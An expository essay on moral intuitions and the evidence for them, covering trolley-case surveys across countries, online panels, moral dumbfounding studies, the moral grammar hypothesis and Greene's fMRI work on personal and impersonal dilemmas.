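# Moral Intuitions and the Evidence of Surveys, Online Experiments and Brain Scans

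## What a moral intuition is and how answers to moral questions are recorded

Moral intuitions are judgements or impressions, formed without conscious reasoning, that something is right or wrong. Philosophers use them as evidence for and against ethical theories. Psychologists study them in experiments, usually by describing a short invented case and asking participants about it. Two cases dominate this research, and both grew out of work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger, and can save the five only by pushing the stranger into the trolley's path.

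Diverting the trolley and pushing someone in front of it both kill one person and save five, yet many people who would divert the trolley refuse to push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented both cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The share was higher in the switch case in all 42 countries.

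Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas and conventionally score the answers as utilitarian or deontological, as in *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*. Finding the sacrifice acceptable counts as a utilitarian answer, after the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall. Refusing counts as a deontological answer, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. These labels describe participants' answers but may not describe the thinking behind them.

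Someone who refuses to push a person in front of a trolley may have felt immediate revulsion, or may have thought for a minute about using people as means. They may also doubt that one body could stop a trolley, remember the case from a philosophy class, or want to finish the survey. So it is an open question whether the recorded answers show what people's moral intuitions are, and a further question whether the answers give anyone a reason to trust or distrust those intuitions.

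### Gut reactions, uninferred beliefs and seemings

"Moral intuition" has at least three meanings. Many psychologists follow Haidt, who defines it in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) as a moral judgement that appears in consciousness suddenly, with a feeling of liking or dislike, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, with no harm to either. Most people immediately call this wrong and only then look for reasons, often without finding any that fit the story. Bedke objects in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that defining intuitions by fast processing is too broad, since hunches and passing impulses are also fast.

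Other writers do not require an intuition to be fast or to involve feeling. They define it as any belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes two problems with this definition. The first is that it includes beliefs formed by perception, such as seeing that it is raining, though restricting it to moral beliefs would solve this. The second, which is harder to solve, is that people can have intuitions they do not believe. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer, and a moral claim can similarly seem true to someone who does not believe it.

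Philosophers who take that comparison seriously usually say that an intuition is a seeming, a state in which something appears true to a person, whether or not the person believes it. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer (2005) defines an intuition as the way something seems when a person thinks about it, before any inference. An intuition need not be immediate. George Bealer's example is the law of logic that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". At first the law may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true.

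The choice of definition changes what counts as data. Huemer discusses a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers who think the best outcome always decides what is right are committed to approving of the killing, but they admit that it still seems wrong. They have no intuition against the killing if intuitions are beliefs, but they do if intuitions are seemings. Huemer thinks this independence from belief makes intuitions useful, because a state that simply followed a person's theory could not test it. A survey that offered only "approve" and "disapprove" would record these philosophers as approving and would not record the seeming.

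Some philosophers doubt that an intellectual seeming is anything more than a conscious inclination to believe. Timothy Williamson reports finding nothing more in his own case. An ordinary survey cannot settle this, because people with a seeming and people with only an inclination would choose the same answer, though there are proposals for measuring seemings more directly.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

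John Rawls, the political philosopher, wanted ethics to start from something sturdier than first reactions. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, laid down seven conditions for what he called a considered judgement:

1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict.
2. The judge has nothing immediate and personal to gain from it.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which rules out invented cases.
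4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges, by and large, reach the same verdict on similar cases and at different times.
7. The judge has not reached the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Answers to trolley cases fail this test badly. The cases are invented, and respondents don't hear from the people involved. Even if every visitor to the website counted as a competent judge, the 51% result on the footbridge case is close to an even split. Rawls's last condition, which he called "intuitive", does bring him close to the intuitionists. But he distinguished "intuitive" from "impulsive", and a considered judgement, unlike Haidt's gut reaction, may follow a long inquiry into the facts.

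Rawls later set less demanding conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person making a considered judgement should be able to judge well, be in a fit state to do so, and have no stake in the result. Rawls also excluded judgements made with hesitation. Critics object to this exclusion because someone with far-right commitments who feels only a faint pull towards equality would have to discard that faint judgement and keep the confident ones.

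Considered judgements are the starting material for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgements and principles to each other until they agree. Suppose a person judges that diverting the trolley is right and pushing the stranger is wrong. The principle "save the greater number" fits the first judgement but contradicts the second. "Never use someone's death as the means of saving others" fits both, because in the switch case the one death is a side effect. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. The second principle appears to forbid diverting the trolley here, yet 72% of the answers that Awad and colleagues collected favoured it. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the majority's verdict has to give up one of them, or amend the principle and try it on more cases.

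To reach a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgements, with minor corrections. To reach a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories, including psychology, and they may have to give up any judgement. Experimental results can therefore matter, because evidence that a judgement depends on something morally irrelevant is a reason to revise it.

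### What happens in a study

The simplest instrument is a vignette, a paragraph of text followed by a question. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, participants read about a man named John who stands at a switch, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether it is morally acceptable for him to throw it. Other researchers use a rating scale, which can measure how strongly a participant approves, but an average rating doesn't show how many people approve. Mean approval in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* was 3.92 for switch-type cases and 3.54 for footbridge-type cases. The difference is statistically significant, but many different divisions of opinion could produce those two means.

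The question participants are asked matters as much as the case they are given. Researchers have asked whether an act is acceptable, what the person in the story should do, and what participants would do themselves. A person can, without contradiction, think that pushing is permissible and know that they could never do it. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to make the sacrifice, and how many people out of 100 would find their choice morally acceptable. In both groups, the likelihood of acting was lower than the estimated acceptability.

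Most vignettes now reach participants through the web. Awad and colleagues added a page with the three trolley cases to the Moral Machine, a popular site about the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors took part by choice, saw pictures and a short text for each case, and answered all three in random order. Other studies pay their participants. For *Online panels in social science research* (2019), Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where a participant's time typically costs researchers between 10 and 25 cents a minute. They recruited a second sample from Prime Panels, a service that draws on the panels of market-research firms. Participants in both samples took a short English vocabulary test, and the survey included four checks on whether they were reading the questions.

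Chandler and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one case, so that a difference in answers would reflect the case and not who saw it. Their version of the switch case made the participant the driver. They offered four answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and merged them into "no" and "yes" for the analysis.

| Participants | Accept in switch case | Accept in footbridge case |
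|---|---|---|
| Website visitors, 42 countries (Awad and colleagues) | 81% | 51% |
| Mechanical Turk (Chandler and colleagues) | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| Mechanical Turk, new to the dilemma | 85.5% | 34.4% |
| Prime Panels, passed vocabulary test | 89.3% | 31.4% |
| Prime Panels, failed vocabulary test | 79.8% | 37.8% |

The gap between the cases appears in every row, but its size varies widely. Some of the variation comes from prior exposure to the dilemma, which shrank the gap. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 61% said they had seen the dilemma in an earlier study, compared with 11% of the panel members who passed the vocabulary test. The website's much higher footbridge figure has no single obvious cause. The sample, wording and pictures all differed, and visitors who answer several cases in a row can try to be consistent.

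Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a physical measurement along with the answer. The participant lies still inside a scanner, reads cases on a screen and presses a button to respond. The scanner detects the firing of nerve cells only indirectly, through a magnetic difference between blood that carries oxygen and blood that has released it. When cells in one region become more active, the vessels around them deliver more oxygen than the cells use, and the signal from that region rises, typically by 1% or less in a task of this sort. The rise peaks around five seconds after the activity and takes several more seconds to fade, so the signals from thoughts a second apart overlap. Each point in the image represents a cube of brain tissue a few millimetres wide that contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells or more.

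Breathing, heartbeat, small head movements and the scanner can change the signal by as much as the task does, so a single trial of the footbridge case gives almost no information about the brain's response to it. Researchers therefore average over many trials. If the noise on one trial has a standard deviation of σ, and the noise on different trials is independent, the average of n trials has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose that a kind of case raises the signal by 0.2% and the noise on one trial has a standard deviation of 1%. After 25 trials the standard error is 0.2%, as large as the effect, and after 100 trials it is 0.1%. Averaging over participants also reduces the noise.

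For this reason researchers such as Joshua Greene, whose scanning studies began in 2001, present dozens of cases that they judge to be alike and average the results. The average describes the whole set, which may not closely resemble the footbridge case. Even an average with little noise shows only where blood oxygen differed between two sets of cases. Inferring an emotion from activity in a region associated with emotion is called reverse inference, and it is risky because most regions take part in several mental processes.

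### From a recorded answer to a moral truth

Suppose someone reads that most participants refuse to push the stranger and concludes that pushing is wrong. That conclusion depends on four inferences, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

First, the answer has to express a judgement that the participant made. The usual overall pattern of answers does not guarantee this. Only 45% of the panel members who failed the vocabulary test passed all four attention checks, yet the group still produced the usual gap between the cases. Participants may also hide their judgements to protect their reputations. Awad and colleagues point to experiments in which people trusted someone less for endorsing the sacrifice.

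The judgement then has to express an intuition rather than a theory or a remembered answer. Bedke notes that two people can have the same seemings about a case but reach opposite judgements, because reflection has led one towards utilitarianism and the other away from it. People who disagree in a survey may therefore still share the same intuition. Haidt also worried that interviews in which a psychologist challenges every answer may produce unnaturally reasoned judgements, and he doubted that they validly measure people's real moral beliefs.

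How far these results apply to people in general depends on who took part. About 20,000 of the website's visitors filled in a survey about themselves. Three quarters were men, three quarters were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. This skew is unlikely to have created the ordering of the cases, which held in all 42 countries and in the paid samples. The percentages are less likely to apply to people in general, because acceptance varied widely between countries, and *Small-scale utilitarianism* documents high acceptance of the sacrifice in a horticultural population in Nicaragua. The evidence that people object to pushing more than to diverting is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they think pushing is wrong.

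The remaining step is to infer a moral truth from an intuition, and a larger sample does not help with that. Huemer defends Phenomenal Conservatism, the principle that people may reasonably take appearances at face value unless something counts against doing so. An intuition then justifies a belief until a specific ground for doubt turns up. Huemer refuses to prove first that intuition is trustworthy, because the same demand would also rule out perception and memory, which no one can show to be reliable without relying on some faculty. More externalist philosophers find this too generous, because the principle would count a person's beliefs as justified even if a demon had fed that person nothing but false appearances. They would prefer to require that the process behind a belief actually tends towards the truth. For Huemer, experiments have to supply the ground for doubt, while for an externalist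 they may show what the process is and whether it has any connection with moral facts.

The words "valid" and "reliable" make these inferences easy to confuse. A psychologist who calls a test valid usually means that it measures what researchers say it measures, which is measurement validity. A psychologist who calls it reliable often means that the same people give the same answers on a second occasion, which is test-retest stability. A philosopher who calls an intuition reliable means that intuitions of that kind tend to be true. This bears on evidential weight, the degree to which having the intuition is a reason to believe its content. One of these properties can easily be present without the others. A questionnaire could accurately detect a bigot's intuition that some races matter less than others, and get the same result every year for thirty years, without giving anyone a reason to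 believe the intuition. Low stability is also hard to interpret without further evidence, because answers that change from month to month may reflect a confusing question, which is a fault in the test, or an intuition that really does come and go.

### Five positions

Researchers and philosophers have drawn very different conclusions from the same answers. Some hold that the regular pattern in them reveals a shared moral capacity, much as judgements about sentences reveal a grammar. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argue that experiments discredit deontological intuitions and leave utilitarianism in a stronger position. More sweeping critics argue that moral intuitions in general are untrustworthy because answers shift with the order and wording of cases. Defenders of traditional moral philosophy reply that survey answers are not the intuitions on which ethics relies, so faults in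 the answers do not discredit those intuitions. Others would give the public's collected judgements some moral weight, as evidence about what is right or as a constraint on policy.

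## The case that answers reveal a shared moral capacity

English speakers can tell at once that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and "chased dog the cat the" isn't, but few could write down the rules of English word order. Noam Chomsky and the linguists who followed him infer such rules, which they call a grammar, from speakers' judgements. They hold that speakers know the grammar without being able to state it. Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* that moral judgement might rest on something similar, and Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) built a research programme on the suggestion in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*. They argue that every human being has a moral faculty, which produces moral judgements from the causes and consequences of actions.

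On this view, answers to trolley cases are the same kind of evidence as judgements about whether sentences are grammatical. One person's refusal to push the stranger could have many causes. But if thousands of people answered a range of cases as though they were applying a certain principle, and most of them couldn't state it, it would be reasonable to think that something in their minds was applying it. Boredom, misreading and a wish to look good all affect survey answers, but they would be unlikely to reproduce a fine distinction from moral philosophy.

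### Means, ends and side effects

The legal scholar John Mikhail has worked out in detail what such a faculty would have to do. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), he describes moral judgement as an unconscious, innate computation that takes a description of an act, analyses it using a moral grammar, and returns a verdict of "permissible" or "impermissible".

Readers of the switch case learn that the bystander can throw a switch, that five people will live and that one will die, but they have to infer which of these events serves which purpose. Mikhail proposes that the reader's mind puts the events in order and labels some of them with categories familiar from law, such as battery, which is harmful contact without consent. It then sorts the events into the agent's end, the means to that end and the side effects. The table shows the result for the two main cases. The bystander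 acts at time 0, and n, o and p stand for intervals after that.

| Time | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | | Bystander touches the man (battery, means) |
| 0 | Bystander throws the switch (means) | Bystander throws the man (battery, means) |
| n | Train turns (means); the five are safe (end) | Train hits the man (battery, means) |
| n + o | Train hits the man (battery, side effect) | The five are safe (end) |
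| p after the impact | Man dies (homicide, side effect) | Man dies (homicide, side effect) |

In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, and the train hits the man afterwards. They would have survived even if the side track had been empty. In the footbridge case, the train hits the man first, and the collision saves the five. His death is a side effect in both cases, since even on the footbridge the bystander needs the man's body to stop the train but does not need him to die. The cases differ in the role of the battery, the harmful contact with the man, which is a side effect in the switch case and a means of saving the five in the footbridge case.

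The grammar needs a principle to get from this analysis to a verdict. Mikhail's candidate is close to the principle of double effect, which may permit harming someone for the greater good if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the necessary means. The principle permits throwing the switch and forbids pushing. Mikhail points out that lawyers also sort events into ends, means and side effects when they argue about the laws of war or physician-assisted suicide.

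In an early study by Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 40 people gave sharply different verdicts on the two cases. Some participants were baffled by their own answers. "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable," one wrote. But 40 people cannot represent humanity, and the two cases are a poor test of double effect because they differ in other ways. Pushing involves physical contact and exposes the man to a new threat, while the switch redirects an existing one.

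### The Moral Sense Test

Mikhail and a Harvard group led by the psychologist Marc Hauser tried to fix both problems with a website, the Moral Sense Test. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) analysed answers from some 5,000 visitors from 120 countries. Each visitor read three dilemmas and one control case with an obvious answer, such as whether a driver may switch a runaway train onto an empty track. The researchers removed the 2.7% who got the control wrong. For the main comparisons they used only the first case each visitor saw, so that one answer could not influence the next.

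In the switch case, a passenger named Denise can turn the train. In the footbridge case, a man named Frank can shove a heavy stranger off the bridge. The comparison included 2,646 people. Among those who read about Denise, 89% called her act permissible, compared with 11% of those who read about Frank.

The researchers wrote a second pair of cases to isolate double effect. Ned and Oscar each stand next to a switch that will send the train onto a side track, where a heavy object will slow it enough to save five men. In Ned's case the object is a man, while in Oscar's it is inanimate and a man is standing in front of it. The action and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only Ned's plan requires the train to hit a man. Among 2,612 participants, 56% thought Ned's act permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was.

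The gap of 16 percentage points between Ned and Oscar is good evidence that the distinction between means and side effects influences judgement. It is also evidence against any theory on which people object only to violence at close quarters, since neither man touches anybody. But the gap between Denise and Frank is 78 points, so something besides double effect must explain much of the resistance to pushing. More than half of the participants also allowed Ned to use a man as a buffer, so double effect seems to sway some people's verdicts without being a rule that everyone obeys.

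In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used the same website to separate three influences on people's judgements. They called these influences principles, meaning only factors that reliably change people's judgements when nothing else changes. The action principle is that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The intention principle is that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and the contact principle is that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

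Their 332 participants rated 32 cases on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one case Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, which saves five people. Three other cases each change one thing. Frank pushes the man by hand. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would have stopped the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar, and the same lever drops a man in front of it as a side effect. Participants judged Evan more leniently than Frank and more harshly than Jeff or Dennis. The researchers built six such pairs for each principle, and 17 of the 18 pairs produced a significant difference in the expected direction. The exception was one of the contact pairs.

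| Principle | Difference in ratings, boxcar pair | Smallest and largest difference, six pairs | Could justify the difference | Denied any moral difference when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.70 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% | 2% |
| Intention | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% | 17% |
| Contact | 1.07 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% | 13% |

### Principles that people follow but can't state

The last two columns come from a later stage of the experiment. Cushman and colleagues showed participants pairs of cases they had judged differently and asked them to explain why. They accepted an explanation as sufficient if it identified a real difference between the cases that could account for the ratings. Most people gave a sufficient explanation for action and omission. For means and side effects, fewer than a third did, and in 22% of the explanations participants said they were unsure how to justify their answers.

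The researchers take this failure as a sign of intuition. If participants had consciously reasoned "this harm is a means, so it is worse", they could have said so when asked a few minutes later. Most could not, though their ratings followed the distinction, so it probably affected their judgements without their awareness. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had studied moral development by analysing the reasons people gave, assuming that those reasons produced their judgements. These results show that the assumption is sometimes false.

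Being able to explain a judgment doesn't show that it came from conscious reasoning, because people can work out a principle after they have judged. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. In the case of the contact principle, many participants correctly identified physical contact as what had swayed them, but some of them then rejected the principle. One wrote of having been "fooled" by the thought that pulling a line was more passive than pushing a man. People who had consciously reasoned from a principle would be unlikely to reject it as soon as they stated it.

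Hauser and colleagues had found a similar failure with the cases of Denise and Frank. Among participants who approved of turning the train but disapproved of shoving the man, 70% of those whose explanations the researchers counted identified no factual difference between the cases. People who had read some moral philosophy did somewhat better, with 41% giving a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of the rest. Ned and Oscar were harder to study, since hardly anyone who saw both cases in one sitting judged them differently. The team therefore sent earlier participants the other case about 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 allowed Oscar's act but not Ned's. The researchers could use explanations from only 23 of those 68, and only three were sufficient.

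Haidt had already made the inability to give reasons famous as "moral dumbfounding", in which a person stubbornly and puzzledly keeps a moral judgement without any reason to support it. In 2000 Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about several stories, including one about a brother and sister who secretly slept together. An interviewer played devil's advocate and reminded students who objected that no harm had come of it. The share who found the siblings' behaviour acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Haidt attributed the judgement that it was wrong to a flash of revulsion.

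Cushman and colleagues saw a flaw in this method. People who are asked why incest is wrong have to defend a moral principle, while people who are asked about Evan and Jeff only have to state it. People who know they think killing is worse than letting die might also fall silent if an interviewer asked why.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) raised a more damaging objection, that the students had reasons all along. The researchers first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. These undergraduates readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

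Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. None of the 19 who heard the devil's advocate changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. They showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded. Yet at the end all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had also offered reasons that would hold even if no harm was done. Some said the act could have caused harm, which is also why people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Others said incest breaks a moral rule. When the interviewer pointed out that they had dropped reasons they still believed, most said they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

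In a final study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and held that breaking a norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Ten of these 14 approved of the act. In interviews with the other four, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle and one explained that he had only been reporting society's view. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53. This figure makes dumbfounding sound rarer than such a small study can establish, because 39 of the students didn't meet both conditions and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. The ten approvals are more informative because they suggest that people who lack a reason to condemn the act mostly don't condemn it.

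This weakens the inference from "could not produce a reason that the researcher accepted" to "had no reason". It does not show that conscious reasoning causes the judgement, however. Royzman and colleagues concede that people may expect harm because they already think an act is wrong, in which case even a sincere reason would not be the cause.

A similar complaint applies to the trolley studies. When Hauser and colleagues examined explanations of the Denise and Frank cases, they began with 597 people and set aside 267 whose answers were blank or added an assumption to the story, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Anyone who believed that had an excellent reason to object to the shove, because it would kill six people instead of five. If all 267 had a genuine reason, the proportion of people with a reason would rise from 30% to about 61%. That is an upper limit, because some answers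 were blank and people probably made up some of the assumptions afterwards. Cushman and colleagues found that participants invoked invented facts or mistaken clicks for 9% of the intention pairs they judged and 5% of the action pairs, although the cases were similar and some appeared in both sets. The higher rate for intention pairs suggests that people invented some of these explanations under pressure, though the 5% could well be sincere.

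### How widely people share the pattern

People in different countries could share a moral capacity in the sense that they rank the cases in the same order, or in the stronger sense that they approve of each sacrifice equally often. The evidence for a common order is strong. Hauser and colleagues divided their visitors into 36 overlapping groups by traits such as nationality, religion, education and age, and reported that every group was more willing to permit Denise's act than Frank's. But all the visitors answered in English, and about 84% of those in the comparison were American.

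Awad and colleagues filled much of this gap by testing the three cases in 42 countries. In every country, approval for the loop case fell between approval for the other two. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had tested the cases in 19 countries. Approval was significantly higher for the switch case than for the loop case in 11 of them, and the two countries where the difference ran the other way had very small samples. The difference is slight, but in Awad and colleagues' data it converged on a similar size across countries as samples grew. They think basic cognitive processes explain the common order better than cultural norms do.

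The level of approval is less consistent across studies. In 2003 and 2004, 11% of Moral Sense Test visitors said pushing was permissible, while average approval in Awad and colleagues' data from 2017 to 2019 was 51%. The wording may account for part of this difference, because Hauser's team asked whether the act was "morally permissible" and Awad's asked what the man on the bridge should do. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of pushing has been rising for decades. An unconscious principle that everyone shares could explain why pushing is less popular than diverting, but it could not by itself explain a 40-point difference in approval of pushing.

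Culture seems to influence these answers. People were more likely to endorse the sacrifice in countries where it is easy to form new relationships. The correlation across 23 countries was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case, and it remained when Awad and colleagues controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. They suggest that losing people's trust by endorsing a sacrifice does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, countries may differ partly in what people are willing to say. But they add that the same pressure could make certain ideas unthinkable, in which case the intuitions themselves would differ.

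In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated an experiment by Greene in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. To test the parts of the pattern separately, they varied whether the agent used personal force, as in a push, and whether the harm was intended. Personal force affected judgement in all three groups of countries. In the West its effect also depended on whether the harm was intended, but for the East and South the evidence of this was inconclusive and changed with the rules for excluding participants. The evidence for a universal aversion to personal force is therefore stronger than the evidence that people everywhere combine force with intention as Western participants do.

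Surveys of internet users in dozens of countries still leave out the people who would provide the most severe test of universality. The high acceptance of sacrifice among the Nicaraguan horticulturalists in *Small-scale utilitarianism* is one reason for caution. Barrett and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, gives another. Awad and colleagues summarise this research as showing that most people think an accidental wrong less bad than a deliberate one, but that the importance of this difference varies between cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies. This is awkward for the moral grammar hypothesis, which relies heavily on the analysis of intentions.

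Defenders of the moral grammar theory can answer with an analogy to language. Languages differ enormously, and Chomsky's followers explain this by supposing that children are born with a universal grammar with a few open settings, which the local language fixes. A moral grammar could have settings too, and one of them might determine how much an accident excuses. This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because unless researchers specify the settings beforehand, they can describe almost any difference between societies as a difference in settings.

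Philosophers have had a similar dispute about intuitions in general. Joshua Knobe argued in 2019 that experiments have shown intuitions to be surprisingly robust across demographic groups. Stich and Machery replied that this misrepresented a literature full of differences. Trolley cases give both sides some evidence, since different groups rank the actions in the same order but differ in how many people approve of each.

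### From a shared pattern to a correct one

If further work in small-scale societies confirmed the common order everywhere, it would be hard to maintain that the order comes from one culture's schooling, religion or law, or from something peculiar to American volunteers. The answers would be good evidence of a widespread human tendency to judge harm by how it comes about as well as by how much there is.

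Even then, the tendency need not come from a specifically moral faculty. Cushman and Young (2011), two of the three people who had proposed the faculty in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, later reported that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect how people represent events in non-moral terms, and they argue that these representations carry the distinctions into moral judgement. On their account, people everywhere might agree about Denise and Frank because they understand actions in the same general way, without a dedicated moral grammar.

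It also wouldn't follow that the shared judgements are true, because morality and language seem to differ here. If all competent speakers of English accept a sentence as grammatical, then it is grammatical, because the language is whatever its speakers collectively do. Most people don't think of morality like that. They think a whole society can be wrong about slavery, even if every other society agrees with it.

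The match between public opinion and the principle of double effect may not be independent support for the principle, because many philosophers fit their principles to their own intuitions about cases. Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that this may be continuous with the ordinary habit of inventing a principle to fit a reaction people have already had. If philosophers and the public share the same reactions, the principle will match the survey results whether or not it is correct.

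An explanation of why people draw the distinction would help. If they draw it because it matters morally, it is encouraging that the distinction is universal. Cushman (2014) reviewed the rival psychological theories of double effect and found that, according to most of them, it is an accidental by-product of how the mind is built. Cushman thinks this may give philosophers some reason to question its moral importance. If one of these by-product theories is right, people in every country could judge Ned more harshly than Oscar even if there were no moral difference between them.

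## The case that experiments discredit one kind of moral intuition

If an intuition is a by-product of how the mind is built, people may have less reason to trust it. Greene and Singer apply this to deontological intuitions. They argue that most people who refuse to push the stranger are reacting to something that makes no moral difference, while people who accept the sacrifice have usually reasoned that five deaths are worse than one.

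### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

Greene began with philosophers' failure to find a principle that fits most people's verdicts on the switch, footbridge and loop cases, and suggested that people judge pushing and diverting differently because of emotion. He proposed that the thought of shoving a man to his death upsets people more than the thought of throwing a switch, and that this reaction determines their verdicts.

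Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, tested two predictions. The first was that cases like the footbridge case would produce more activity in brain regions associated with emotion. The second was that people who approve of pushing would take longer to answer, because they have to answer against their feelings. A similar delay occurs in the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, because they read the word automatically.

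To average out the noise in the scans, the team assembled about 60 dilemmas. They used the responses of pilot participants to separate the moral ones from non-moral ones, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders then classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the proposed action met three conditions:

1. It could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm.
2. The harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group.
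3. The harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

The team later summed up the conditions for a personal dilemma as "me hurt you". All other moral dilemmas were "impersonal". The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, killing one person to give their organs to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal dilemmas included a switch case in which the participant drives the trolley, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would cause more deaths than the alternatives. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, a critique of Greene's argument, Berker (2009) counts 22 personal, 19 impersonal and 20 non-moral dilemmas in the second of the two experiments.

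Nine undergraduates took part in each experiment. They read each dilemma on three screens at their own pace and pressed a button to call the action "appropriate" or "inappropriate", with a limit of 46 seconds. At least 14 seconds then passed before the next dilemma, so that the blood-oxygen signal could return to its resting level. Their answers to the trolley and footbridge cases followed the usual pattern. The table compares brain activity during personal dilemmas with activity during the other two kinds. Working memory is the short-term store that people use when they reason.

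| Region | Function the team linked to it | Activity during personal dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal gyrus | Emotion | Higher in both experiments |
| Posterior cingulate gyrus | Emotion | Higher in both experiments |
| Angular gyrus, both sides | Emotion | Higher in both experiments |
| Parietal lobe, both sides | Working memory | Lower in both experiments |
| Right middle frontal gyrus | Working memory | Lower in the first experiment only |

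Personal dilemmas may contain more upsetting words, so the team tested whether reading such words could explain the main result. Five participants named the colours of emotional and neutral words in the scanner. The emotional words did not significantly activate the three emotion-related regions, so reading them could not easily explain the result.

The response times also seemed to fit. In the second experiment, participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to accept a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one. In the other dilemmas, accepting and rejecting took about equally long. To check whether people were just slow to give unusual answers, the team had included personal dilemmas in which most participants accept the harm, and these acceptances were slow too. But Greene conceded in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a work in progress, that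 analyzing the 2001 times by dilemma removes the support they had appeared to give.

In 2001 the team described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They offered an explanation of why people judge the two cases differently but did not claim that either judgement was right or wrong.

### Two processes that compete

Greene developed the emotional explanation into dual-process theory, which says that two kinds of mental process produce answers to moral dilemmas. One is fast and automatic. When a person thinks of the act, an emotional response immediately inclines them for or against it. The other is slower and controlled, and uses neutral representations, which don't trigger any particular behaviour. People sometimes need to avoid cars and sometimes need to approach them, for example, so it helps to be able to think about a car without an urge to do either.

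The theory connects these processes to moral judgement in three claims:

1. Automatic emotional responses drive most deontological answers.
2. Controlled reasoning about costs and benefits drives most utilitarian answers.
3. When the two processes favour different answers, they compete to determine the person's verdict.

In the switch case, the emotional response is weak and cost-benefit reasoning usually prevails. In the footbridge case, the emotional response is strong enough that most people refuse.

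Greene (2008) qualifies his view in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*. He applies the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" to answers, whoever gives them, so Thomson's approval of turning the trolley counts as utilitarian even though she is not a utilitarian. He suspects that all moral judgement involves some feeling. He compares the feelings behind utilitarian judgements to a currency, which people can weigh and exchange, and those behind deontological judgements to an alarm. He accepts that someone could reach a deontological verdict by carefully applying Kant's principles, but thinks people rarely do.

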